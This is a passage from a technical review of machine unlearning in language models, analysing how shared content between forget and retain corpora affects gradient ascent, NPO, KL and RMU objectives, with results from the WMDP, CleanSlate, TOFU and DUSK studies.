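No layer removed the biology knowledge without also damaging the model's general performance. Biology accuracy stayed at 62% or more at 26 of the 29 layers. At layers 6 and 10, both biology and MMLU accuracy fell to near the guessing rate of 25%, which means that the model had stopped working in general. At layer 8, biology accuracy was 49.9% and MMLU accuracy was 38.3%.

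Dang and colleagues attribute this to overlapping text. They may be right, but the weight on the retain loss could also explain it. That weight was 1,200, which suited Wikitext. When the retain documents are biology papers, the activations on them resemble those on the forget papers, so the same weight holds the forget activations in place much more firmly, even if the retain corpus contains no hazardous facts. A run with a smaller weight, or without the most similar documents, would have helped to separate the effect of resemblance from that of leakage.

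Li and colleagues also relied on an observation from practice when they chose Wikitext, explaining that the model might otherwise relearn the target. They reported no count of leaked documents, but another of their tests bears on leakage. They unlearned hazardous knowledge from Mistral-7B, an open model, then trained it further on ordinary text from their security corpora until the loss levelled off, and its score on the hazardous security questions recovered. They describe the training text as the retain corpus in the method but as the forget corpus in the caption to the results. If the method description is right, supposedly harmless material was enough to restore the knowledge. That could mean leakage, or it could mean that the unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge and any related text would have restored it.

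Using a retain corpus that is dissimilar to the forget corpus also carries risk. When Dang and colleagues used Adaptive RMU at layer 7 to remove economics, law and physics, with Wikitext as the retain corpus, accuracy on the remaining MMLU subjects fell from 58.9% to 39.4%.

### The footprint of songs and books

WMDP's builders chose their own forget documents, but a rights holder's request usually names a work, and the developer has to find the text. *What to Forget in Unlearning* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studies this step with CleanSlate, a benchmark of 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, most of them out of copyright. The aim is to stop a model from reproducing a work's text while preserving the model's factual knowledge of the work.

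They use the term corpus footprint for all the documents and passages that can support a model in continuing a work's text. To measure it they count exact word matches with Infini-gram mini, an index that can search a web crawl of about nine trillion tokens. Their main measure is coverage, the share of a work's words that lie inside a run of at least N words that also occurs in the corpus. For a work w of m words and a corpus C,

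$$\mathrm{cov}_{\geq N}(w; C) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{word } j \text{ lies in a run of} \geq N \text{ words of } w \text{ that occurs in } C\big]$$

The measure excludes runs shorter than five words, since those recur by coincidence. It is also conservative because a difference in spacing or capitals breaks a match and paraphrases do not count.

Footprints grow in two ways. One is outward diffusion, the spread of a work after its release. Jha and colleagues looked for the lyrics of Rick Astley's *Never Gonna Give You Up* in the midtraining mix of Olmo 3, an open model family whose training data are public. Midtraining follows the main pretraining and uses a smaller, more selected body of text. Runs of at least five words covered 94.2% of the lyrics and runs of at least 25 words covered 56.4%, spread over at least 147 documents. The lyrics appear in a Python file on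 GitHub, a *Baltimore Sun* report about a flash mob and a restaurant review that works the chorus into a passage about a sandwich, among other places. A work can also spread quickly. Morgan Wallen's *Smile* came out on 31 December 2024, and a web crawl from January 2025 already contained the whole song in runs of 50 words or more, some of which appeared more than 10,000 times.

A retain corpus taken from the open web can contain leaked lines in documents that no search by title, artist or subject would flag, such as a Python file that quotes song lyrics.

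In inward diffusion, a new work contains text that was in the corpus before the work was written. The Weeknd's *Red Terror* (2025) has about 20% coverage at seven words in the same midtraining mix, whose data end in December 2024, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. These matches in the retain corpus aren't leakage from the song. A model retrained without the song would still know the poem, so deleting every matching document would remove knowledge that should be kept under the retraining standard. Publication dates, where they exist, can distinguish such matches from leakage, which an n-gram score can't do.

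Jha and colleagues also compared footprints with what models reproduce. They gave a model 100 characters of a work and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 100. They called the passage extractable if that probability was at least 0.001. In their case studies, extractable passages often fell where exact matches were densest, such as in choruses and famous quotations. They treat this comparison as a diagnostic. A reproduced passage does not prove that some document in the training data contained it. For example, Llama-3.1-8B gave high probabilities to parts of The Weeknd's *Drive*, which came out after the model's training, because the chorus is so repetitive that the prompt is enough to predict what follows.

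The main experiment tested whether a corpus search can supply a good forget corpus. Each request named up to 50 works that the model could partly reproduce. Two kinds of search then looked for matching text:

- BM25 is a standard ranking formula for keyword search that gives more weight to rarer words. It returned the 100 best-matching segments for each work. Jha and colleagues ran it on the midtraining mix and, separately, on about 11% of the pretraining mix.
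- The exact-match search used Infini-gram mini on the midtraining mix to find the longest character strings that each work had in common with the corpus.

They cut the retrieved text into passages of 200 characters, kept at most 128 per work and unlearned them with SimNPO, a version of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model. They also built a forget corpus from the very passages that the test would use. They call this the evaluation-aware curator, and it is a check on the experiment, since no developer would know the test in advance. The table gives averages over six models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The first two columns show how much the number of extractable passages fell, and the last two show the change in score, in percentage points, on questions about the works' content and on six general ability tests.

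| Source of the forget corpus | Requested works | Other works | Content questions | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining mix | 21.4% | 23.4% | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| BM25, midtraining mix | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Exact match, midtraining mix | 21.6% | 26.2% | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Evaluation-aware | 99.4% | 86.3% | −6.5 | −5.5 |

Every search-based forget corpus suppressed the other works slightly more than the requested ones. The evaluation-aware corpus removed nearly all of the requested text along with most of everything else, and it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the general tests by 10.4 points.

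Results varied widely around the averages. With BM25 on the pretraining mix, the requested works lost 43.1% of their extractable passages on Olmo-3-32B but only 1.0% on Olmo-3-7B, a smaller model of the same family. The unlearning method mattered as much as the model. On the three smallest models (Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B), the same BM25 forget corpora produced an average fall of 10.5% under SimNPO, 32.8% under RMU and 98.2% under UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a copy of itself whose score for the true next word has been lowered. It also removed 83.5% of the extractable passages in the other works. So the BM25 search had found usable text, but SimNPO had little effect with it at these settings.

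Jha and colleagues conclude that a song's supporting text overlaps with that of many other songs, which makes selective removal hard. Three features of the design weaken that explanation. The retain corpus was Wikitext in every run, with nothing included to protect lyrics, so if the models lost the ability to recite songs in general, the result would be the same without any shared text. The forget corpora also differed in size. For Olmo-3-32B, the evaluation-aware corpus had 67,323 passages, while the one BM25 retrieved from the pretraining mix had 2,737, and with a fixed number of passes through the data, more passages mean more updates. Finally, the searched corpora are Olmo 3's training data, but four of the six models come from other developers and were trained on other data.

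The measure of damage also needs care, because it counts a loss when a model can no longer recite a song that nobody asked it to forget. A developer worried about copyright might welcome that loss, but would still want the model to quote out-of-copyright books.

### Does measured overlap predict difficulty?

A developer would like a number, computed before training starts, that shows how hard the unlearning will be. The best-known attempt comes from image classifiers. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed an entanglement score that uses the trained model's own embeddings, taken from the layer just before its final decision. With $\mu_R$, $\mu_F$ and $\mu$ for the mean embeddings of the retain set R, the forget set F and all the training data, and $\phi$ for the embedding of one image, the score is

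$$ES = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}(\phi_i - \mu_R)^2 + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j \in F}(\phi_j - \mu_F)^2}{\frac{1}{2}\big((\mu_R - \mu)^2 + (\mu_F - \mu)^2\big)}$$

The score's numerator measures how spread out each set is, and its denominator measures how far apart their centres lie. For example, if each embedding is a single number, with retain images at 0 and 2 and forget images at 8 and 10, each set has a spread of 1 and a centre 4 away from the overall mean, so the score is (1 + 1)/4², or 0.125. If the forget images are at 1 and 3 instead, each centre is only 0.5 from the overall mean, and the score rises to (1 + 1)/0.5², or 8.

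Zhao and colleagues built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement by sorting the training images by distance from the overall mean and taking consecutive blocks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the average entanglement scores for the three levels were about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. The researchers judged each unlearning method by how closely its accuracy on forget, retain and test images matched that of a retrained model. Every method did worse with high entanglement than with low. Methods that teach the model a wrong label for each forget image were affected most, probably because the model also learns the wrong label for retain images close to the relabelled ones.

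The score works as a ranking within one dataset but means little across datasets. The low setting for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, scored 964, almost as high as the medium setting for CIFAR-10. The score also depends only on averages, so if twenty of the *Courier*'s articles have exact copies in the retain corpus, those copies would hardly change it, even though they are the clearest leakage in the case.

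A further finding of theirs complicates the picture for text. They define how far a model has memorised an example i as the gain in accuracy on i from including it in training:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

Most of the tested methods unlearned low-scoring examples more easily, because the original model already behaves much like the retrained one on them and little has to change. A fact that several sources report, such as the Ostrel death toll, tends to have a low score for any one of them, while the inspector's name would score high. Overlap therefore leaves less knowledge to remove but makes the rest harder to remove without disturbing neighbouring knowledge. Combining both effects into one score would hide them.

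The evidence for language models is thinner and less encouraging. Dang and colleagues found more overlap between the security corpora than between the biology ones, for both single tokens and token pairs. Yet with the specialist retain corpora, security was easier to unlearn at layer 7, the opposite of what we would expect if overlap predicted difficulty. Accuracy fell by about 10 points on the hazardous security questions and about 1 on the biology ones, while MMLU hardly changed. Two pairs of corpora are too few to be conclusive, and the hazardous security score had less room to fall. In CleanSlate, the same forget corpus was almost completely removed or hardly removed at all depending on the method, so a measure computed from the two corpora alone could not have predicted the outcome.

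Testing the flagged documents directly is more informative. A developer can run a short unlearning trial with them in the retain corpus, then repeat it with the same number of unflagged documents instead. If the model keeps more of the target knowledge in the first run, the flagged documents are helping to preserve it. If the results are similar, the detection method has probably found only shared vocabulary, or the unlearning method is too weak for the retain corpus to matter.

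## What shared content does to the forget and retain objectives

When the same document is in both corpora, the forget loss lowers its probability while the retain loss raises it. The result depends on how many copies each corpus holds, the retain weight λ, and the losses the developer chooses. For most common losses, the developer can work out the result before training.

### One document in both corpora

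Suppose the developer uses gradient ascent, with the ordinary prediction loss as the retain loss. Let $\ell(x;\theta)$ be the prediction loss on document x, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the text. With $n_f$ forget documents and $n_r$ retain documents, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{x \in D_f}\ell(x;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{n_r}\sum_{x \in D_r}\ell(x;\theta)$$

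If a document occurs once in the forget corpus and c times in the retain corpus, its loss appears once in the first sum and c times in the second. Its net weight is therefore

$$w = -\frac{1}{n_f} + \frac{\lambda c}{n_r}$$

Training makes a text less probable when its weight is negative and more probable when its weight is positive. With the *Courier*'s 1,000 articles to forget and 5,000 retain documents, an article with c copies in the retain set has a weight of −1/1000 + λc/5000. At λ = 1, one copy changes the weight from −0.001 to −0.0008, which weakens forgetting by a fifth. Five copies cancel the forget loss exactly, and with six or more, the model learns the article that the developer wanted to remove.

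The two losses cancel when the number of leaked copies is $c = n_r/(\lambda n_f)$. Raising λ from 1 to 5 to protect the model's general abilities therefore lowers this number from five to one. Cutting the retain corpus to 1,000 documents has the same effect. A larger retain corpus reduces the weight of each leaked copy, but it also weakens the protection that the corpus gives to any single shared fact.

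When only part of a document is copied, the weight is determined separately for each passage. If a site reprinted the first 40% of an article, the weight is about −0.0008 for those paragraphs and remains −0.001 for the rest.

Under gradient ascent, a small negative weight on an article still raises its loss without limit, just more slowly. One copy in the retain corpus therefore delays the article's removal, and how much of the article survives depends on when the developer stops training.

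### Whether training reaches the copy

The net weight is an average, and a short run can end up far from it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, describe the usual procedure, in which each step draws one small batch from the forget corpus and one from the retain corpus. If the batches are the same size, one pass through the *Courier*'s 1,000 articles uses only 1,000 retain documents. When the program draws them at random and can draw the same one twice, the chance that it draws a given copy at least once is

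$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{5000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.18$$

If it never draws the same document twice, the chance is exactly 20%.

At λ = 1, the average of one fifth less forgetting therefore combines very different outcomes. In about 82% of runs the model never trains on the copy, and it forgets the article at full strength. In about 16% it trains on the copy once, which roughly offsets the one forget step on that article. In the remaining 2% it trains on the copy at least twice and on balance learns the article. Of the twenty *Courier* articles with identical copies, a run would train on the copies of about four, and which four would depend on the random seed.

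Whether the retain objective protects a shared fact is also uncertain. If only one retain document gives the death toll, a run of this length has an 18% chance of training on it, so the run will probably do nothing to preserve a fact that a retrained model would know. If ten documents give the death toll, the chance of training on at least one is about 86%.

Published runs are also short. Dang and colleagues trained for 500 steps with a batch size of four, so their run used at most 2,000 retain passages if each batch held four passages from each corpus. Any particular document in a retain corpus of 5,000 would then have a 33% chance of being drawn. A developer should record which retain documents a run used, because a search of the whole corpus can find leakage that had no effect on the model.

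### Negative preference optimization

NPO's brake, the fading of its push as forgetting proceeds, makes leaked copies more important. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, define its loss on a forget text as

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{p(x;\theta)}{p(x;\theta_0)}$$

Here r is the probability that the model gives the text now, divided by the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a setting that controls how soon the brake acts. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient ascent update multiplied by

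$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

Before the first step, r is 1, so W is 1 and NPO makes the same update as gradient ascent. When $r^{\beta}$ has fallen to 0.1, W is about 0.18, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. Zhang and colleagues designed the loss this way because gradient ascent makes a model collapse. They show that in a simple classifier, gradient ascent keeps making updates of roughly the same size for an example the model has already unlearned, so the weights keep drifting.

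The retain loss is not damped in this way. A document with c retain copies now has a net weight of $-W/n_f + \lambda c/n_r$, so the retain loss outweighs the forget loss once W falls below $\lambda c\, n_f/n_r$. The document's probability settles where W equals this threshold. The table uses the *Courier*'s corpora with λ = 1, gives the gradient ascent weight as a multiple of 1/1000, and ignores any influence from other documents.

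| Retain copies | Net weight under gradient ascent | Value at which $r^{\beta}$ settles under NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | Falls towards 0 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.11 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 (the original model's level) |
| 6 | +0.2 | 1.5 |

One copy only slows gradient ascent, but under NPO it sets a floor below which the article's probability won't fall.

For long texts, that floor can be very high, because r uses the probability of the whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. With β = 1, a text of 500 tokens reaches the floor of one ninth when its average token is only about 0.4% less probable, which would hardly stop the model from reciting it. With β = 0.1, the drop is about 4%. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero, so the floor disappears in that limit. SimNPO, the variant that Jha and colleagues used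 on song lyrics, divides the log-probability by the text's length, so its brake depends on the average token instead.

These figures assume that both losses are sums over tokens. If the code averages the retain loss over tokens but sums the forget loss, the retain side is 500 times weaker for this article, and $r^{\beta}$ settles at about 1/5,000 instead of 1/9. A developer should check how the code computes both losses before reusing a λ from a paper.

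### A KL retain loss

Before the first step, the model and the original are identical, so the KL divergence between their predictions is zero. Zero is the lowest value KL divergence can take, so its gradient is also zero. The first update therefore comes from the forget loss alone, however many copies of the forget text the retain corpus contains, and the retain loss can affect only later updates.

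A small example shows how strong that effect is. Suppose that at some point in an article the model chooses between two possible next words, and the original model gave the article's word a probability of 0.9. Let p be its probability now and let $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, with $z_0$ as the original value. Gradient ascent pushes z down with a force of 1 − p. With the KL divergence as Zhang and colleagues define it, from the current model to the original, the retain copies pull z back up with a force of $\kappa\,p(1-p)(z_0 - z)$, where $\kappa = \lambda c\,n_f/n_r$. The pull as a share of the push is

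$$\kappa\, p\,(z_0 - z)$$

With one retain copy in the *Courier*'s case, κ is 0.2. The share is zero at the start, peaks at 22% when p is about 0.5, and falls to about 1% when p reaches 0.01. If the retain loss were the prediction loss, the share would be 20% throughout. So one copy cannot stop gradient ascent with either loss, but the KL loss also gives almost no resistance at the beginning and end of forgetting.

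With NPO at β = 1, the word's probability settles at 0.1 when the retain loss is the prediction loss and at about 0.0001 when it is the KL loss. The KL loss therefore reduces the harm from a leaked document but also gives a shared fact less protection. Training with the KL loss also never makes the model know a text better than it originally did, because the loss's gradient vanishes once the model is back at its original predictions. Six copies of the article would raise its probability above the original value under the prediction loss, but not under the KL loss.

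The example is much simpler than a real model, which chooses among many thousands of tokens and uses the same weights for all of them. The result also depends on the direction of the divergence. If the developer measures it from the original model to the current one, the pull rises steadily to 18% of the push at low probabilities instead of fading.

### Representation misdirection

RMU's forget target is the random direction u, taken as a vector of length 1, multiplied by a size s, and its retain target is the original model's activation $h_0$. If one text is in both corpora, its activation h has both targets, and the loss on that text is

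$$\lVert h - s u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h - h_0\rVert^2$$

where α is the retain weight. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives $(h - su) + \alpha(h - h_0) = 0$, so the activation that minimises the loss is

$$h^* = \frac{s u + \alpha h_0}{1 + \alpha}$$

This is a weighted average of the two targets. For Zephyr-7B, Dang and colleagues used s = 6.5 and α = 1200, which give

$$h^* = 0.0054\,u + 0.9992\,h_0$$

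The activation moves only 1/1201 of the way to the forget target, so it stays almost unchanged. At a retain weight of 350, the lowest that Li and colleagues used, it would move 1/351 of the way.

In the *Courier*'s case, one copy among 5,000 retain documents reduces the effective α from 1200 to 240, so the activation moves 1/241 of the way, or about 0.4%. With an α of 5 instead of 1200, it would move halfway. One leaked copy therefore protects its text almost completely under RMU, whereas under gradient ascent it weakens forgetting by a fifth. The copy protects the text only if it appears in one of the batches. As with the KL loss, the retain loss also has no gradient at the first step, because h starts at $h_0$.

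The calculation assumes the activation can move anywhere, but Dang and colleagues update the weights of three layers, and those weights process every input. Retain documents that only resemble the forget text can therefore also keep its activations from moving, which may have happened with the specialist retain corpora.

### Restated facts

With identical copies, both losses have the same gradient up to its weight, so the net weight settles the matter. When two documents state the same fact in different words, their gradients differ. Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the prediction loss on a forget document $x_f$, and $g_r$ the gradient on a retain document $x_r$. One step of gradient ascent with learning rate η moves the weights from θ to $\theta + \eta g_f$. For a small step, the loss on the retain document changes by

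$$\Delta \ell(x_r) \approx \eta\,\langle g_f, g_r\rangle$$

The inner product $\langle g_f, g_r\rangle$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. If it is positive, a step that forgets the forget document also raises the loss on the retain document, which is called gradient conflict. If it is zero, the step does not change the retain loss, to first order. If the two documents are identical, the inner product equals the squared length of their gradient.

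Papers use different signs for this quantity. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, call theirs the G-effect and use the gradient of the forget loss, which is $-g_f$ for gradient ascent, so a negative value for the retained data means harm. Xiao and colleagues also define conflict as a negative inner product.

When two documents state the same fact in different words, they share only part of their gradients. A document's gradient is a sum over its tokens, and each term gives the change in weights that would make that token more probable after the words before it. In Jeung and colleagues' example of the Tokyo earthquake, the newspaper's sentence trains the model to produce the magnitude as a number, while Wikipedia's trains it to produce "strong". The preceding words differ too. The two gradients overlap only where both sentences use the same weights,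 such as any that connect Tokyo with an earthquake that week.

To see what this does to the objective, suppose that each gradient divides neatly into a part a for the fact and a part b for the wording, so that $g_f = a + b_f$ and $g_r = a + b_r$, with all the parts at right angles to one another. The inner product is then the squared length of a. If a makes up 30% of each gradient's squared length, and the two gradients are equally long, a forget step harms the restatement 30% as much as it would harm a copy. With c restatements in the retain corpus, the gradient of the whole objective contains

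$$\left(-\frac{1}{n_f} + \frac{\lambda c}{n_r}\right) a \;-\; \frac{1}{n_f}\, b_f$$

plus terms for the wording of the retain documents. The fact has the same net weight as a copied document, but the forget document's own wording keeps its full weight of −1/1000. So if five rival papers give the death toll, at λ = 1 the model would keep the number while losing the *Courier*'s sentences about it. That suits a request to delete a source, but five retained summaries would keep a step in making a pathogen in the model just as well.

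Real gradients will not divide so neatly. A restatement that uses the word "strong" reinforces only part of the information in the magnitude, and different restatements may depend on different weights, so cancelling the forget loss on a fact would probably take more than five restatements. The inner product also describes only one small step, and both gradients change as the model does. A developer can recompute the inner product during training, or project out the part of the forget gradient that conflicts with the retain gradient.

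Inner products can be large even when the forget and retain data share no facts. Wang and colleagues tracked the G-effect while they used gradient ascent to remove 5% of TOFU's invented authors from Llama-2-7B over about 60 steps. The value for the forget data fell from about 0 to −350,000, and the value for the other data also fell, on a similar scale. TOFU's authors were invented separately, so the model got worse at the retained answers even though they didn't contain the facts it had to forget. The effect was strongest in the model's early layers, which Wang and colleagues associate with general knowledge.

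They trace the damage mainly to the form of the gradient. Since $\nabla \log p = \frac{1}{p}\nabla p$, a token's share of the update grows as its probability p falls, so gradient ascent concentrates on tokens the model has already forgotten. Most of the harm came between steps 20 and 40. When they limited how far unlearning went, for example by weighting each token by its probability, the gain in forgetting exceeded the harm to other data.

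### Forget text the model never learned

A forget corpus can also damage a model if it contains text the model never learned. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies requests from people who can't see what a model has memorised about them. They may leave out facts the model has memorised and include others it hasn't, a mismatch the paper calls forget-set misalignment.

Their controlled experiment used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 20 of TOFU's 200 invented authors as targets. For each target, they divided fifteen question-answer pairs into three groups of five. The model learned the first two groups in advance, and the request to forget covered only one of them. The third group contained facts the model had never seen, which the request could also include. The model also learned all twenty questions about each of the other 180 authors, which served as the retained knowledge.

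Kim and colleagues then ran gradient ascent, with no retain loss, on two versions of the forget set. One contained only the learned facts in the request, and the other also included the facts the model had never learned. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer before unlearning and after 60 steps.

| Forget set | Learned, in the request | Learned, left out | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
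| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Learned facts only | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |
| Learned and never-learned facts | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

Adding facts that the model had never learned hardly improved forgetting (0.312 to 0.292) but lowered the probability of correct answers about the other authors from 0.658 to 0.412. Both runs took the same number of steps, so extra training doesn't explain the difference.

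To find where the damage came from, Kim and colleagues divided the change in the retain loss between the two groups in the forget set. With L for the learned facts, N for the never-learned ones and F for both together,

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{retain}} \approx \eta\,\frac{|L|}{|F|}\,\langle g_L, g_{\text{retain}}\rangle + \eta\,\frac{|N|}{|F|}\,\langle g_N, g_{\text{retain}}\rangle$$

The second inner product was much larger than the first throughout training. They conclude that the text the model had never learned caused most of the damage. They argue that because its gradient has no memorised fact to act on, it overlaps broadly with the gradient of everything the model should keep.

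The two-word example above suggests a further reason. In that example, gradient ascent gives a word a push of 1 − p. At the first step, a learned answer with a probability of 0.995 gets a push of 0.005, while an unfamiliar answer with a probability of 0.1 gets a push of 0.9, 180 times as large. NPO does not prevent this at first, because its weight is 1 for every text before the first update.

The measured probabilities support a weaker claim than "most". Unlearning only the learned facts lowered the probability of the other authors' answers by 0.337, and adding the never-learned facts lowered it by a further 0.246. The second run's batches contained fewer learned facts, so these numbers don't exactly separate the two effects, but unlearning the learned facts clearly did a good deal of harm by itself.

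Kim and colleagues also compared three ways of building a forget set for TOFU without access to the original data. They counted how many of the requested facts were outside the set the model had been trained on, and measured how far the retain loss rose from its starting value of 0.45.

| How they built the forget set | Facts never learned | Rise in retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall by a language model | 91% | 3.53 |
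| The procedure from the RWKU benchmark | 68% | 0.31 |
| Their own method, which has the model state what it knows and checks that it answers consistently | 54% | 0.11 |

The order matches their explanation, but there are only three forget sets, and they differ in wording and size as well as in the share of unfamiliar facts.

Their main TOFU results fit the explanation less well. Gradient ascent on the original forget data, which contained only facts the model had learned, lowered the probability of correct answers on retained questions from 0.989 to 0.331. Gradient ascent on their own forget set, more than half of which was unfamiliar to the model, lowered it only to 0.621. The original data also produced more forgetting, with a probability of 0.303 on the forget questions compared with 0.372, but that difference is small compared with the difference on retained questions.

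Adding a retain loss reversed the order. Retained answers had a probability of 0.843 with the original data and between 0.759 and 0.781 with the three substitutes, and the original data still gave the most forgetting. So never-learned text seems to be one important cause of damage among several, and how much it matters depends on whether a retain loss counters the general harm.

Damage to retained knowledge is therefore not enough to show that the corpora overlap. Before training, the *Courier*'s developer should test how well the original model knows each of the 1,000 articles and consider leaving out those it doesn't know. This matters most if the developer has already removed shared facts from the forget corpus. The model probably learned facts that many outlets reported, but may never have learned a name that appeared once in a regional paper. Removing the shared facts could leave a forget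 corpus with a larger share of text that the model never knew.

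## What happened to shared facts in experiments

A fact that appears in several retained documents should survive unlearning. This is hard to check on real data because nobody knows which documents the model learned each fact from. With DUSK, Jeung and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the facts and choosing which documents would contain them.

### How DUSK works

GPT-4 generated 120 fictional professors and 20 questions and answers about each, covering details such as department, office number, hobby and favourite theorem. Each answer is one word or a short noun phrase. At first GPT-4 gave 2010 for nearly 40% of the graduation years, so a model could have scored well by guessing. Four rounds of changes to the prompts made the answers more varied.

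GPT-4 then wrote a profile of each professor in five styles: a career timeline, a feature story, an interview, a news report and a list. Jeung and colleagues arranged the 600 profiles into five documents of 120 each. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, in a different style each time, and the facts about them are the shared facts. Each of the other sixty appears in only one document, which contains all five of that professor's profiles, and each document has twelve such professors. One document is the forget corpus and the other four are the retain corpus.

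The model for unlearning was Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, trained on all five documents for five epochs (passes through the data). The standard for comparison was a retrained model, a second copy trained on only the four retained documents.

DUSK has seven measures. Three are average ROUGE-L scores on questions about the professors, one each for facts found only in the forget document, shared facts, and facts found only in the retained documents. A fourth averages scores on six general tests, including arithmetic, trivia and MMLU. A fifth gives the model the start of a passage from the forget document and compares the wording of its continuation with the original. The last two use a membership inference attack, which uses a model's probabilities to predict whether the model was trained on a text. Privacy leakage compares the attack's success on the forget document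 for the unlearned model and the retrained model, and retain deviation does the same for the retained documents.

Jeung and colleagues tested nine settings. Six were gradient ascent and NPO, each run alone, with a prediction loss on the retained documents, or with a KL loss on those documents. The other three were RMU, task vectors, and TAU, which applies gradient ascent to the most strongly memorised texts and then subtracts a task vector. To compare the settings at similar levels of damage, they stopped each one at the first epoch in which the score on unique retained facts fell below 70.

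The percentages in the table show the change from the retrained model.

| Setting | Epochs | Unique forget facts | Shared facts | Unique retained facts | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained model | – | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 3 | 24.3 | 50.7 (−48%) | 52.5 (−38%) | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction loss | 3 | 38.2 | 63.7 (−35%) | 63.6 (−25%) | 39.0 |
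| Gradient ascent, KL loss | 3 | 24.9 | 56.2 (−43%) | 57.4 (−32%) | 38.6 |
| NPO | 3 | 43.0 | 73.4 (−25%) | 69.6 (−18%) | 39.5 |
| NPO, prediction loss | 4 | 27.1 | 54.4 (−45%) | 51.1 (−40%) | 37.8 |
| NPO, KL loss | 4 | 30.4 | 52.7 (−46%) | 52.8 (−38%) | 37.7 |
| RMU | 30 | 55.1 | 74.0 (−25%) | 64.0 (−25%) | 39.1 |
| Task vectors | 4 | 35.3 | 62.4 (−37%) | 69.1 (−19%) | 40.3 |
| TAU | 1 | 27.5 | 33.5 (−66%) | 50.7 (−40%) | 35.8 |

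Retraining removed nearly all the facts unique to the forget corpus and left the shared ones intact. No unlearning method came close to that. Gradient ascent lost about half of the shared facts, and its score on the unique forget facts was still nearly five times that of the retrained model. NPO and RMU kept about three quarters of the shared facts but also half or more of the unique forget facts.

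Unlearning methods removed wording more easily than facts. ROUGE-L between the model's continuations and the forget document was 0.64 before unlearning and 0.35 for the retrained model. Gradient ascent lowered it to 0.22, below the retrained model's score, so a developer who checked only for copied text would have concluded that unlearning had succeeded.

The average score on the general tests fell by less than five points in every setting, and most of the tests hardly changed, but the loss in arithmetic was large. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the retrained model scored 26.8%, while gradient ascent scored 12.5% and TAU 11.2%, so the damage extended beyond professors.

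The attack-based measures also need to be read alongside the others. RMU's retain deviation was 0.1%, the only one within the 5% that Jeung and colleagues allow, but RMU had lost a quarter of the retained answers. Its privacy leakage was −98.6%, where −100% is the value before unlearning, so the attack could still recognise the forget document almost perfectly.

### Why the retained documents did not protect the shared facts

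Gradient ascent alone, NPO alone, task vectors and TAU do not use the retained documents during unlearning, so they have no step to restore shared facts that the forget updates damage.

The other five settings use the retained documents. Each shared professor has one of the 120 profiles in the forget document and four of the 480 in the retain corpus, so with the retain weight of 1 that Jeung and colleagues used, the two losses would cancel if every profile trained the same weights equally. But gradient ascent with a prediction loss lost 35% of the shared score. Compared with gradient ascent alone, which also ran for three epochs, adding the prediction loss raised the shared score by 13.0 points, the unique retained score by 11.1 and the unique forget score by 13.9. The prediction loss seems to have slowed the whole run without specifically protecting the shared facts. The KL loss gave a better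 tradeoff, raising the shared score by 5.5 points and the unique retained score by 4.9 while weakening forgetting by 0.6. These figures have no measure of spread, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

One likely reason is that the professors resemble one another. Every profile covers the same twenty attributes, and the test questions take the same forms, so an update that makes the model worse at naming one professor's hobby probably makes it worse at naming the others'. The runs were also short. If each profile is one training example, a batch size of 32 gives about four steps per epoch, so the retain loss had only about a dozen steps over three epochs to reverse the damage.

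Jeung and colleagues report that shared facts suffered more than unique retained facts in most settings, and conclude that overlap makes knowledge vulnerable. Under gradient ascent, the shared score fell by 48% and the unique retained score by 38%. Since the unique retained facts never appeared in the forget document, overlap cannot explain their loss, and most of the loss of shared facts would presumably have happened without it too. Overlap might explain only the remaining ten percentage points. That gap was between five and eight points for the NPO settings and zero for RMU, where both scores fell by 25%.

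The gap is largest for task vectors (18 points) and TAU (26 points). That fits how they work, since the model copy trained on the forget document also learns its sixty shared profiles, and the subtraction removes those along with the unique ones.

The stopping rule also affects the results in the table. No run could stop until it had lost at least a sixth of its score on unique retained facts, so every row shows a damaged model. The amount of damage varies because the rule was checked only once per epoch, and final scores on those facts range from 50.7 to 69.6. NPO alone appears to preserve shared facts much better than NPO with a retain loss, but it stopped after three epochs with a score just below the threshold, while the two versions with a retain loss ran for a fourth epoch and forgot more of everything. Jeung and colleagues also plotted the scores epoch by epoch, and in almost all settings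 shared facts declined along with unique forget facts. Stopping earlier would therefore have saved shared facts mainly by leaving more of the target in place.

RMU's figures say little about the method as its inventors used it, with a retain weight of at least 350 instead of 1.

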